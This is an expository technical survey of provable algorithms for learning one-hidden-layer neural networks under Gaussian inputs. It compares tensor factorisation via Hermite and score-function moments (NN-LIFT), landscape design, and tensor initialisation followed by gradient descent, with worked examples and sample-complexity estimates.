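# Provable polynomial-time methods for learning one-hidden-layer neural networks: tensor factorisation, landscape design and cross-entropy guarantees compared

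## The problem: recovering a small network from labelled examples

In machine learning, a one-hidden-layer neural network is a function that turns a list of d input numbers, x, into a single output. It forms k weighted sums of the inputs, passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ, and adds up the results using a second set of weights:

f(x) = Σ a_i σ(w_i·x), with i running from 1 to k.

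Each term is one hidden neuron. Its hidden weight vector w_i holds its input weights, the number a_i is its output coefficient, and the function σ is the activation. The two most important activations here are the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Real networks usually also add a constant, called a bias, inside each neuron, but most of the theory leaves it out.

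Practitioners fit such networks by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them in whatever direction lowers the error on a set of examples. This usually works, but there is no general proof that it finds good weights. Theorists therefore study a simpler case, in which the labelled examples come from a network of this form, called the teacher. They ask whether an algorithm can provably find the teacher, or another network (the student) that does just as well, in a reasonable time. This setting is deliberately generous because it guarantees that some student fits the labels as well as anything could, which is not guaranteed for real data.

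The labels may be exact or noisy. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, assume exact labels, y = f(x). Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, add a random error with mean zero. Such noise does fairly little harm because it averages out as examples accumulate. Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, distinguishes it from a worse case, in which the average label at a given x isn't the output of any network of the assumed form. More data won't remove this mismatch.

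### Finding the weights, or only predicting well

"Learning the network" can mean parameter recovery or a prediction guarantee, and *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan, 2021) discusses both. Parameter recovery means finding the teacher's w_i and a_i to within a small error. A prediction guarantee, or PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, requires only that, with high probability, the algorithm outputs a function h whose error on new inputs is at most ε. The function h need not be a k-neuron network, or a network at all. Some papers measure the prediction error by the mean square and others by its root, which changes the exponents in a bound but never makes a polynomial bound exponential.

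A learner that approximately recovers the weights also predicts accurately, because under Gaussian inputs, moving a unit weight vector by a distance δ changes that ReLU's output by at most δ in root mean square. But a network can predict perfectly even when all its weight vectors are wrong. For example, three unit vectors in the plane at 120° to one another sum to zero. If each has output coefficient 1, the linear halves of max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2 cancel, and the network computes ½ Σ |w_i·x|. Negating all three vectors leaves this function unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish the two networks. Awasthi and colleagues prove that sign ambiguities of this sort are the only obstacle to recovery besides reordering, provided that no output coefficient is zero and no two weight vectors are parallel. They also prove that these ambiguities disappear when the weight vectors are linearly independent.

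Sample complexity is the number of labelled examples that suffices, and running time is the amount of computation. Running time is at least as large as sample complexity, since an algorithm has to read its examples, but it can be vastly larger. For example, a network with d = 100 and k = 10 has a thousand hidden weights, so an algorithm that tries ten possible values for each has 10^1000 candidate networks to check. The number of examples needed to pick a good candidate grows only with the logarithm of that count, so thousands or perhaps millions might be enough, but checking every candidate is infeasible. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) make the same point about networks with positive output coefficients in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*: it was already known that polynomially many samples carry enough information, and the open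 problem was computing the answer from them.

### Why some assumption is needed

Without restrictions the problem is intractable, and it takes only one neuron to get there. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, proved that finding the single ReLU with the smallest squared error on an arbitrary data set is NP-hard, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Even getting within a large factor of the smallest error is NP-hard. (Single-neuron hardness has a longer history: Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2015), in *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity*, credit a result of this kind to Šíma in 2002.)

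If the labels come from a teacher network with a single ReLU, then one ReLU fits every label exactly, and its weights w can be found by linear programming. Each example with a positive label gives an equation, w·x = y, and each example with label zero gives an inequality, w·x ≤ 0. Computers can solve the resulting linear program quickly. This method fails with two neurons because we can't tell which neurons were active on each example. Goel and colleagues show that for any fixed number of neurons k ≥ 2, the problem is NP-hard again, even with perfect labels.

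These proofs apply to a learner that must return a k-neuron network. A learner free to choose its form of output apparently can do no better in the worst case. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) reviews earlier results that rule out efficient prediction for one-hidden-layer networks on arbitrary inputs. Those results rest on assumptions from cryptography and average-case complexity that are stronger than P ≠ NP but widely believed.

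So the theory has to restrict something, and there are two obvious candidates: the inputs and the weights. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016) treats them as separate assumptions, each with its own idea of what counts as "natural". For inputs, the usual choice is the standard Gaussian, in which the d numbers are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. For weights, "natural" has two meanings. In Daniely and Vardi's sense, the weights look random, and a natural property is one that holds with high probability when somebody draws the weights from, say, a normal distribution. Elsewhere it means well conditioned: no weight vector is close to a combination of the others. The two overlap a good deal. Random vectors are almost always well conditioned if k is comfortably below d, and adding a little random noise to any fixed set of weights usually makes it non-degenerate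 too. (Theorists call this last set-up smoothed analysis. An adversary picks the weights, chance then perturbs them, and the algorithm has to succeed on most perturbations.)

Assuming natural weights is not enough to make learning easy. Daniely and Vardi found that when the weights are random and an adversary then picks the inputs, learning stays hard with only about (log d)² hidden neurons, provided that a well-studied problem about random logical formulas is hard. It follows that no property shared by most random networks can make learning easy for every input distribution. Assuming Gaussian inputs is not enough either once there is a second hidden layer. In *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023), Daniely, Srebro and Vardi concluded that efficient algorithms seem to need assumptions about both the weights and the inputs. This was consistent with *Most Neural Networks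 Are Almost Learnable* (2023), which reported that the efficient algorithms then known for ReLU networks covered only one hidden layer and restricted both the inputs and the weights.

For one hidden layer, that conclusion now looks too strong. In October 2026 Zheng and, separately, Diakonikolas and colleagues gave polynomial-time algorithms for Gaussian inputs that put no condition on the hidden weight vectors. They still assume that the network's output coefficients are positive. When the coefficients have mixed signs, there is evidence that assuming Gaussian inputs is not enough for a broad family of algorithms.

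The Gaussian assumption is somewhat suspect. Janzamin and colleagues remark that classification problems never have Gaussian inputs in practice. Theorists use the assumption anyway, mainly because it gives an exact result for a calculation that most of the algorithms depend on.

### Tensors and Hermite polynomials

A vector is a list of numbers with one index, and a matrix is a grid with two. A tensor of order m has m indices, so in dimension d it holds d^m numbers. The simplest are rank-one tensors, which come from multiplying the entries of a single vector in every combination. For w = (0.6, 0.8), the order-2 tensor w^⊗2 is the grid with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The order-3 tensor w^⊗3 has eight entries, one of which is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.288. If you multiply u^⊗m and v^⊗m entry by entry and add up the products, you get (u·v)^m, the dot product raised to the power m.

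Hermite polynomials are what the powers 1, z, z², z³ and so on turn into when z is a standard Gaussian number and each power gives up whatever the lower ones already account for. For example, z² has average 1, so the second Hermite polynomial is z² − 1. And z³ is correlated with z, so the third is z³ − 3z. The list begins

He_0 = 1, He_1 = z, He_2 = z² − 1, He_3 = z³ − 3z, He_4 = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

Any two different Hermite polynomials He_m(z) are uncorrelated. The average of He_m(z)² is m!, so dividing He_m by √(m!) gives a polynomial h_m with mean square 1. Every activation in this theory is a weighted sum of these polynomials, σ(z) = Σ c_m h_m(z), where the coefficient c_m is the average of σ(z) h_m(z).

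### The identity behind most of the methods

Now for the calculation. The Hermite polynomials have a compact definition, exp(tz − t²/2) = Σ He_m(z) t^m/m!. Take two unit vectors u and v and a standard Gaussian input x. The average of exp(p·x) is exp(‖p‖²/2) for any vector p, and using this with p = tu + sv gives

E[exp(t u·x − t²/2) · exp(s v·x − s²/2)] = exp(st u·v),

where E means the average over inputs. The right-hand side contains only terms in which s and t have the same power. Matching powers on the two sides, the average of h_m(u·x) h_n(v·x) is (u·v)^m when m = n and zero otherwise.

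Apply this to the teacher, with every w_i a unit vector. Expand each neuron in Hermite polynomials, multiply the label by h_m(v·x) for some unit vector v, and take the average. Every degree except m drops out:

E[y h_m(v·x)] = c_m Σ a_i (w_i·v)^m.

But (w_i·v)^m is just w_i^⊗m multiplied entry by entry with v^⊗m and summed. Since the equation holds for every v, it fixes the whole tensor:

E[y H_m(x)] = c_m Σ a_i w_i^⊗m.

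Here H_m(x) is the Hermite tensor, the order-m array whose inner product with v^⊗m is h_m(v·x). For m = 2 it is the matrix (xxᵀ − I)/√2, where I is the identity matrix. The left-hand side is the degree-m Hermite moment of the label, which can be estimated by averaging over the examples, without knowing anything about the teacher. The right-hand side is a sum of k rank-one tensors, one per neuron, built from the vectors to be recovered. Label noise with mean zero at every input doesn't change the moment, though more examples may be needed to estimate it.

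The matrix Σ a_i w_i w_iᵀ doesn't determine the vectors w_i, which is why the methods use tensors of order 3 and above even though matrices are much easier to handle. In the plane, any two perpendicular unit vectors with coefficients of 1 give the identity matrix, so the degree-2 moment is the same for every such pair. The matrix does determine the subspace that the vectors span, at least when they are linearly independent. Tensors of order 3 and above usually have only one decomposition into rank-one terms, and efficient algorithms can find it under suitable conditions.

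For the ReLU, we can assume without loss of generality that the w_i are unit vectors. Doubling w_i has the same effect as doubling a_i, so the length of w_i can be absorbed into a_i. This isn't true of the sigmoid. Zhong and colleagues show that the identity still holds in that case for the directions of the w_i, but each term has an extra factor that depends on the length of that neuron's weight vector.

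### The ReLU's coefficients

An identity with c_m in front is useless when c_m is zero, so it matters which coefficients vanish. For the ReLU, the split max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2 answers this quickly. The first half is pure degree 1. The second half is symmetric about zero and contains only even degrees. So every odd coefficient from degree 3 on is zero. For the even ones, integrate by parts twice: the second derivative of the ReLU is a spike at zero, which leaves the value of a lower Hermite polynomial at that point. Zheng gives the result as

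c_0 = 1/√(2π), c_1 = 1/2, c_2j = (−1)^(j−1) (2j−3)!! / √(2π(2j)!) for j ≥ 1,

where the double factorial multiplies every second number (5!! = 5 × 3 × 1) and (−1)!! counts as 1. Awasthi and colleagues have the same signed formula. Ge and colleagues print a different one, with no sign and with the double factorial squared.

| Degree | Correct coefficient | As printed by Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
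| 2 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| 4 | −0.081 | 0.081 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| 8 | −0.030 | 0.447 |

The printed coefficients can't be right, because the squares of all the coefficients must add up to the average of ReLU(z)², which is 1/2, and the squares of the printed values already sum to more than that by degree 8. The mistake seems to be a confusion between the coefficient and its square. The theorems still hold, since the proofs need only a non-zero coefficient at degree 4. But the paper's loss function includes that coefficient's sign, so anyone implementing it for the ReLU has to use the minus sign.

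Which moments an algorithm can use depends on which ones are zero. With ReLUs the degree-3 moment is zero, and the first one that can separate the neurons is degree 4, which has 100 million entries in dimension 100. A sigmoid minus the constant 1/2 is an odd function, so with sigmoids the moments of degrees 2 and 4 are zero and the algorithm can use degree 3. Even moments also can't distinguish w from −w, because both give the same tensor. For ReLU networks the orientation has to come from degree 1, where the average of y times x equals ½ Σ a_i w_i. In the example of the three vectors at 120°, that sum is zero for both the vectors and their negatives, so it doesn't reveal the orientation.

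### Nearly parallel neurons and the condition number

Many guarantees depend on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the w_i. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. For two unit vectors at an angle θ, the singular values are √(1 + cos θ) and √(1 − cos θ), so κ = cot(θ/2). This is 1 when the vectors are perpendicular, about 11 at 10° and about 115 at 1°, and it goes to infinity as the vectors become parallel.

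Suppose both output coefficients are 1 and the angle is 1°. In the degree-2 moment, the direction the two neurons share appears with weight close to 2, while the direction that separates them appears with weight 1 − cos θ, about 0.00015. Averaging n examples leaves an error that shrinks like 1/√n, so just seeing the second direction above the noise takes on the order of tens of millions of examples. A learner that only wants to predict has a much easier time. It can replace both neurons with a single one of double weight halfway between them, at a cost of at most 0.02 in root-mean-square error. A large κ is a serious problem for recovery and may be no problem at all for prediction. (The output coefficients matter here. Give the two neurons large coefficients of opposite sign, and the small difference between them becomes the whole function.)

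Zhong and colleagues use a second conditioning measure, λ, the product of all k singular values divided by the k-th power of the smallest. Like κ, it equals 1 for perpendicular unit vectors, but it can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If 19 of 20 singular values are twice the smallest, κ is only 2 while λ is 2^19, or about half a million. A bound that is polynomial in λ can therefore be exponential in k.

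### Reordering the neurons

However good the conditioning, labelled examples can't determine the order of the neurons. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so swapping two neurons along with their output coefficients leaves the function unchanged. A network with k distinct neurons therefore has k! equivalent descriptions, more than 3.6 million of them for k = 10. This causes no problem for defining recovery, because the error is the distance under the best matching between the student's neurons and the teacher's.

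Reordering the neurons leaves the network's output unchanged, and this symmetry makes optimisation harder. Suppose the teacher has two neurons with equal output coefficients. The settings (w_1, w_2) and (w_2, w_1) both match the teacher exactly, but the point halfway between them gives both neurons the same vector, (w_1 + w_2)/2, so the network effectively has only one neuron. The loss is zero at both ends and positive in the middle, so it lacks the convexity that would make optimisation easy. Ge and colleagues point out that any loss function over the weights has this symmetry, and therefore an exponential number of separate minima. The tensor Σ a_i w_i^⊗m is the same for all k! orderings of the neurons, so a method that starts by estimating it from the data doesn't have to choose among them.

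## Factorising a tensor of label moments

In 2015 Janzamin and colleagues turned this idea into a complete training method, which they named NN-LIFT (Neural Network LearnIng using Feature Tensors). The method estimates a third-order tensor from the labelled examples and splits it into rank-one terms, which gives the hidden weight vectors. Simpler tools then supply the remaining parameters. Here the teacher may have biases, so the average label at input x is

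f(x) = b_0 + Σ a_i σ(w_i·x + b_i),

where every w_i has length 1. Labels can be real numbers, or they can be 0 or 1, in which case f(x) is the probability of a 1. The inputs don't have to be Gaussian either. They can follow any smooth probability density p(x), as long as the learner knows what it is.

### Averaging the third derivative

The Hermite moments are one case of a more general construction. Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2014), in *Score Function Features for Discriminative Learning*, defined the score function of order m as

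S_m(x) = (−1)^m ∇^m p(x) / p(x),

where ∇^m p(x) is the tensor of all m-th partial derivatives of the density. They proved that

E[y S_m(x)] = E[∇^m f(x)].

So multiplying the labels by the score function and averaging gives the average m-th derivative of the unknown function f. The case m = 1 is a standard result in statistics, Stein's identity, and takes one integration by parts:

E[y S_1(x)] = −∫ f(x) ∇p(x) dx = ∫ p(x) ∇f(x) dx = E[∇f(x)].

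The p(x) in the denominator of S_1 cancels the p(x) in the average, and the boundary term disappears if f(x)p(x) falls to zero at the edge of the inputs' range. Each further integration by parts moves one more derivative from p to f. This is useful because p is known and can be differentiated, but f is unknown. For a standard Gaussian, S_m is √(m!) times the Hermite tensor H_m. For other densities, the score functions need not be polynomials.

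Now differentiate the network three times. By the chain rule, each derivative with respect to an input coordinate multiplies neuron i by that coordinate of w_i. Writing w_i(q) for the q-th entry of w_i,

∂³f / ∂x_q ∂x_r ∂x_s = Σ a_i σ‴(w_i·x + b_i) w_i(q) w_i(r) w_i(s).

The input x now appears only inside σ‴, which is a single number for each neuron. Averaging over inputs turns that number into a constant and leaves the weights alone:

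E[y S_3(x)] = Σ λ_i w_i^⊗3, with λ_i = a_i E[σ‴(w_i·x + b_i)].

The nonlinearity and the biases affect only the coefficients λ_i. NN-LIFT estimates the left-hand side by averaging y S_3(x) over the n examples and then has to find the rank-one terms on the right.

### Two perpendicular neurons

Suppose a network has two inputs and two neurons, with w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1), and both neurons have coefficient 1 in every moment. The second-order moment is then the identity matrix, as it would be for any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors. To compare it with the higher orders, we can contract the order-m tensor with a unit vector u = (cos θ, sin θ) in every index, which gives cos^m θ + sin^m θ.

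| θ | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15° | 1 | 0.919 | 0.875 |
| 30° | 1 | 0.775 | 0.625 |
| 45° | 1 | 0.707 | 0.5 |

At order 2 the value is 1 in every direction. At order 4 it is cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ = 1 − ½ sin²2θ, which reaches 1 only at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. These are the directions of the two neurons and their negatives, so maximising this function finds the neurons up to sign. The order-3 value also peaks at w_1 and w_2, but it is −1 at −w_1 and −w_2.

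NN-LIFT finds the peaks by tensor power iteration. Let T be the third-order tensor, and let T(I, u, u) be the vector that results from contracting two of its three indices with u. The update is

u ← T(I, u, u) / ‖T(I, u, u)‖.

In the example, T(I, u, u) = (cos²θ, sin²θ), so each step squares tan θ. Starting from 30°, the angle falls to 18.4°, then 6.3°, 0.7° and 0.009°. The same iteration with the second-order matrix would stay at 30°, because that matrix is the identity.

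More generally, suppose T = Σ μ_i v_i^⊗3 with perpendicular unit vectors v_i and positive μ_i. If u has component c_i along v_i, the update changes c_i to μ_i c_i² before rescaling. The ratio of the largest μ_i|c_i| to each of the others therefore squares at every step, and u converges to the corresponding v_i. *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) proves that the stable endpoints of this process are exactly the v_i. After finding one, NN-LIFT subtracts its rank-one term from T and searches for the next neuron. Each search uses several starting points and keeps the result with the largest T(u, u, u).

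Janzamin and colleagues compared the tensor method with ordinary training by plotting both loss surfaces for a small classification task with two hidden neurons. The squared-error surface had spurious local minima and the tensor surface had none. The plots vary one neuron's weights and fix the other's at random values, so they illustrate the difference but do not establish that it holds in general.

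### Making the components perpendicular

Real weight vectors are rarely perpendicular, so NN-LIFT first applies a linear change of coordinates known as whitening. It uses the second-order moment

M_2 = E[y S_2(x)] = Σ λ̃_i w_i w_iᵀ, with λ̃_i = a_i E[σ″(w_i·x + b_i)],

and builds a d × k matrix W such that WᵀM_2W = I. The columns of W are the eigenvectors of M_2, each divided by the square root of its eigenvalue. Set v_i = √λ̃_i Wᵀw_i and let V be the k × k matrix with these columns. Then VVᵀ = WᵀM_2W = I, and since V is square, its columns are perpendicular unit vectors.

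For example, take two unit vectors 60° apart with λ̃_1 = λ̃_2 = 1. M_2 has one eigenvector halfway between them, with eigenvalue 1.5, and another perpendicular to it, with eigenvalue 0.5. In the eigenvector basis, the original vectors are (0.866, −0.5) and (0.866, 0.5). Dividing the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 gives (0.707, −0.707) and (0.707, 0.707), which are perpendicular.

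Contracting T with W in all three indices shrinks it from d × d × d to k × k × k and makes its components perpendicular. Power iteration then finds the v_i, and reversing the change of coordinates gives the w_i. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) notes that whitening works only when the original components are linearly independent. The method therefore requires k ≤ d, which *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (2017) calls a severe restriction for some other uses of the technique, such as fitting mixtures of Gaussians.

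The whitening step also has a gap. The theorem assumes only that the λ̃_i are non-zero, but the construction takes their square roots, so they must all be positive (or all negative, if the sign of M_2 is flipped). If the signs are mixed, no real matrix W satisfies WᵀM_2W = I. With sigmoid neurons and Gaussian inputs, for example, the average of σ″ has the opposite sign to the bias, so even a network with positive output coefficients fails if it has biases of both signs. If a bias is zero, the corresponding λ̃_i is zero too. For that case the paper replaces M_2 with T(I, I, g), where g is a random vector, but the new coefficients λ_i(w_i·g) have random signs. For ten perpendicular weight vectors, all ten signs agree with probability 1/512.

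The gap looks repairable. For two random vectors g and h, multiplying T(I, I, g) by the pseudo-inverse of T(I, I, h) gives a matrix whose eigenvectors are the w_i, with eigenvalues (w_i·g)/(w_i·h), whatever the signs of the coefficients. This method needs no whitening, but its sample bound would need a separate proof.

### Biases and output coefficients

Once the directions are known, 2k + 1 numbers remain: the biases, the output coefficients and the constant b_0. NN-LIFT gets the biases from a Fourier transform, which writes a function as a sum of waves. A neuron σ(w_i·x + b_i) varies only along w_i, so all its waves travel along w_i. Its bias shifts it along that direction, which changes the phase of each wave but not its strength. For each neuron, NN-LIFT therefore draws random frequencies of length ½ in a narrow cone around the estimated w_i. It multiplies each label by the corresponding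 wave, divides by p(x), and averages. The phase of the result is πb_i plus a known constant. Phases repeat every 2π, so the theorem assumes that |b_i| ≤ 1.

Dividing by p(x) is the delicate step because an example from a low-density region gets an enormous weight. The theorem assumes the density never falls below some constant ψ, and 1/ψ enters the full sample bound. For a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, a typical input lies at distance 10 from the origin, where the density is about 2 × 10^−62. The paper also describes a safer alternative, which adds neurons one at a time and tries a grid of values for each bias. This takes little computation because the most demanding step, finding a direction in d dimensions, is already done.

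Once the directions and biases are fixed, the network's output is linear in a_i and b_0. NN-LIFT computes every neuron's output on every example and fits a_i and b_0 by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients. This requires solving one linear system with k + 1 unknowns.

The regression also fixes a sign problem. Because (−w)^⊗3 = −w^⊗3, the tensor is the same if w_i and λ_i both change sign, and power iteration may return either version. The theorem assumes that σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z), which holds for the sigmoid. A neuron whose direction and bias are both negated then outputs one minus the correct value, and the regression corrects this by changing the sign of a_i and adjusting b_0. This doesn't work for ReLUs, because max(0, −z) = max(0, z) − z. Negating a ReLU's input leaves an extra linear term, and the regression would need the network's inputs as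 additional features to absorb it.

### When the third-order tensor is missing a neuron

A neuron with λ_i = 0 doesn't appear in the tensor, so the theorem requires every λ_i to be non-zero. Whether λ_i is zero depends on the activation, the bias and the input density together. With standard Gaussian inputs and a step activation, which jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, λ_i is proportional to b_i² − 1. A neuron with a bias of exactly 1 or −1 is therefore missing from the tensor, and one with a bias near those values is hard to detect.

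For a ReLU without a bias, λ_i is zero under Gaussian inputs because the degree-3 Hermite coefficient is zero, so the learner has to use the fourth-order tensor instead. Zhong and colleagues contract one of its indices with a random vector to get a third-order tensor that still contains all the weight vectors. A ReLU with a non-zero bias has a non-zero λ_i, because λ_i is proportional to the slope of the Gaussian density at −b_i, which is zero only when b_i = 0.

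The inputs must also have a differentiable density, which excludes binary inputs. Janzamin and colleagues point out that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because learning with binary inputs includes the problem of learning parities from noisy labels, which researchers widely believe is intractable. (A parity is 1 if an odd number of chosen inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.)

### More neurons than inputs

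When k is larger than d, the weight vectors can't be linearly independent, so whitening fails. NN-LIFT handles this case by replacing each w_i with w_i ⊗ w_i, the list of all d² products of two of its entries. These lists are the columns of the Khatri-Rao product of the hidden weight matrix with itself. For example, three unit vectors in the plane at 0°, 60° and 120° are linearly dependent, but their lists of products are linearly independent.

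To use these longer vectors, the learner estimates the sixth-order tensor Σ λ_i w_i^⊗6, where λ_i now contains the average sixth derivative of σ, and groups its six indices into three pairs. The result is a third-order tensor in dimension d² with components w_i ⊗ w_i, and the rest of the algorithm runs as before. Under the theorem, k can then grow in proportion to d², provided that the new vectors are linearly independent. They usually are, and Janzamin and colleagues cite a smoothed-analysis result that a small random perturbation of the weights is enough to ensure this. Because each w_i ⊗ w_i is symmetric, the limit is d(d+1)/2 neurons, or 5,050 when d = 100. Grouping more indices raises the limit to higher powers of d.

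However, the number of entries grows quickly with the tensor's order, and the estimation noise grows accordingly. In 100 dimensions, a sixth-order tensor has 10¹² entries. If the inputs are Gaussian and the neurons are sigmoids without biases, the sixth-order tensor is zero, like the second- and fourth-order ones, so the learner would have to use order 7.

### Labels that don't come from a network

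Janzamin and colleagues also give a bound for an arbitrary target function f, based on earlier work on approximation. In *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, Barron (1994) split a fitted network's error into a part from having only k neurons and a part from having only n examples. With the best choice of k, he bounds the mean squared error by a constant times C_f √((d/n) log n), where C_f is the average frequency in the Fourier transform of f, weighted by strength. C_f is large for functions that fluctuate rapidly.

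For NN-LIFT the corresponding bound on the mean squared error is

O(r² C_f²) (1/√k + δ)² + O(ε²),

where r is the largest length of an input and δ measures how far the activation is from a step function. For a step function δ = 0, and the first term shrinks like 1/k.

The bound holds only if C_f is small enough. For standard Gaussian inputs, C_f must be at most about λ_min/(r d^1.5), where λ_min is the smallest |λ_i| in the approximating network. But that network's output coefficients are at most 2C_f, so λ_min is at most about 5C_f. Substituting this into the condition cancels C_f. With r close to √d, the condition then requires d² to be smaller than some constant times logarithmic factors. The stated conditions therefore can't all hold for standard Gaussian inputs in high dimension. This doesn't affect the guarantee for labels that do come from a network.

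### How many examples, and how much computing

For labels that come from a network with k ≤ d, and standard Gaussian inputs, the informal version of the main theorem says that NN-LIFT reaches a root-mean-square error of about ε with

n ≈ k d³ s_max² / (ε² s_min⁶)

examples, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the hidden weight matrix. The factor d³ is there because S_3(x) is roughly x^⊗3, whose squared length is ‖x‖⁶, or about d³. The sixth power comes from whitening, which can magnify noise by 1/s_min in each of the three indices, or 1/s_min³ altogether. Since noise falls only as 1/√n, cancelling that magnification takes 1/s_min⁶ times as many examples. Reversing the whitening adds the factor s_max².

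With d = 100, k = 10, ε = 0.1 and perpendicular weight vectors, the formula gives 10⁹ examples. Janzamin and colleagues put the sample complexity of Barron's estimator at about kd/ε², which is 10⁵ here. But that estimator has to search for each weight vector in d dimensions, which can take time exponential in d. NN-LIFT runs in polynomial time but uses about d² = 10,000 times as many examples.

Perpendicular vectors are the best case, and halving s_min alone multiplies the requirement by 64. Ten random unit vectors in 100 dimensions have singular values between roughly 0.68 and 1.32, which raises the requirement to about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ examples. With fifty random vectors, the singular values range from about 0.29 to 1.71, and the requirement is about 2 × 10¹³. The full theorem also includes factors that the informal version omits, such as 1/λ_min². For a sigmoid neuron with a bias near zero,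 the average of σ‴ is only about −0.06, so this factor is roughly 250 when the output coefficient is 1. These are upper bounds, and the method may need fewer examples in practice, but they give little reason to expect the number to be small.

Janzamin and colleagues claim that the computing cost is comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version of gradient descent that updates the weights after each small batch of examples. The claim rests on never building the tensor. For Gaussian inputs and a unit vector u,

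S_3(x)(I, u, u) = ((x·u)² − 1) x − 2(x·u) u,

so one example's contribution to a power-iteration step takes only about d operations. The total is of order nkdR, where R is the number of starting points, and one pass of SGD over the same data costs about nkd. Run in parallel, the two take a similar time, although NN-LIFT uses more processors by a factor proportional to d.

This comparison counts operations and doesn't include timed runs. It assumes that the learner already has the score function in a convenient form, as with Gaussian inputs. The theorem also lets R grow as a polynomial in k. Most importantly, the comparison assumes that both methods use the same number of examples. In the case above, nkd is 10¹², which modern hardware can handle easily, but a billion labelled examples would be much harder to obtain.

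Zhong and colleagues avoid the factor d³ by first using a second-order matrix to estimate the k-dimensional subspace that the weight vectors span. They then estimate the third-order tensor only within that subspace, where it has k³ entries instead of d³. This reduces the number of examples needed to d/ε² times a polynomial in k, κ and log d. Halving the error still takes four times as many examples, so they use the tensor only for a rough first estimate of the weights, which they then refine by gradient descent.

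## Descending from a good starting point, with squared loss and with cross-entropy

For labels without noise, Zhong and colleagues prove that a tensor start followed by gradient descent recovers the teacher's weights from about

n ≈ d · log(1/ε) · poly(k, λ)

examples, where ε is the relative error in the weights and poly means some polynomial. As before, λ is the conditioning product s_1 s_2 ··· s_k / s_k^k, with the singular values s_1 to s_k in decreasing order. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.001 triples log(1/ε). A pure tensor method, whose cost grows like 1/ε², would need 10,000 times as many examples.

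### Why the loss is bowl-shaped near the teacher

Gradient descent converges quickly inside a region of local strong convexity, where the loss curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. To see when the squared loss does this, start at the teacher's weights and move each w_i by a small amount t in the direction u_i. The output changes by about t Σ a_i σ′(w_i·x)(u_i·x), so the loss (half the mean squared error) rises by t²/2 times

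E[(Σ a_i σ′(w_i·x)(u_i·x))²].

This average is the curvature. It is zero only if the neurons' separate changes cancel at every input, which can happen for some activations. With linear neurons, σ′ is always 1, so adding u to one weight vector and subtracting it from another with the same coefficient leaves the output unchanged. With σ(z) = z² and equal coefficients, the changes also cancel if w_1 moves in the direction of w_2 and w_2 moves in the direction of −w_1. The same ambiguity prevents the matrix Σ a_i w_i w_iᵀ from identifying the vectors. ReLUs avoid this because each one is active on a different half of the input space.

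Zhong and colleagues measure this property of an activation with a number ρ. For a standard Gaussian z, let α_q = E[σ′(sz) z^q] and β_q = E[σ′(sz)² z^q]. The part of their definition that matters for the curvature is

ρ(s) = min{β_0 − α_0² − α_1², β_2 − α_1² − α_2²}.

For the ReLU both expressions equal 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.091, whatever the value of s. For linear and quadratic activations ρ is zero. If the weight vectors are perpendicular unit vectors and the output coefficients are 1 or −1, the curvature is at least ρ in every direction. For other linearly independent vectors, Zhong and colleagues prove that it is at least

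a_min² ρ(s_k) / (κ²λ),

where a_min is the smallest |a_i|. They also show that the loss on a finite sample has nearly the same curvature at weights close enough to the teacher's. The radius they prove shrinks like 1/(k²κ⁵λ²), so the starting point has to be very good.

### Finding the starting point

The tensor step splits its examples into three parts. It uses one part to estimate the weight vectors' subspace from a d × d moment matrix, and another to estimate the small k × k × k tensor within that subspace. Keeping the parts separate makes errors in the subspace independent of errors in the tensor.

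The bound is linear in d because only the subspace estimate takes place in d dimensions, and finding the main directions of a d × d matrix takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d. Zhong and colleagues decompose the small tensor with a method that works for components that aren't perpendicular, so it avoids the problem that mixed signs cause for NN-LIFT's whitening step.

The method estimates the lengths and signs from the third part of the data. Here it assumes a homogeneous activation, meaning that σ(cz) = c^p σ(z) for every positive c and some fixed power p (p = 1 for the ReLU). The size of each output coefficient can then be absorbed into the weight vector, which leaves a coefficient of 1 or −1. A rough estimate is enough to tell these two values apart, so the tensor step finds the output coefficients exactly and gradient descent only has to adjust the hidden weights.

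### New examples at every step

The curvature result for finite samples applies only to weights chosen independently of the examples. After one step of gradient descent, the weights depend on the examples, and they could in principle have moved to a point where the loss measured on those examples is misleading. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing a new batch for every step. The number of steps grows like log(1/ε), so the number of examples does too.

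Nobody trains networks this way. Zhong and colleagues themselves reuse the same examples in their experiments and report that the algorithm still works well.

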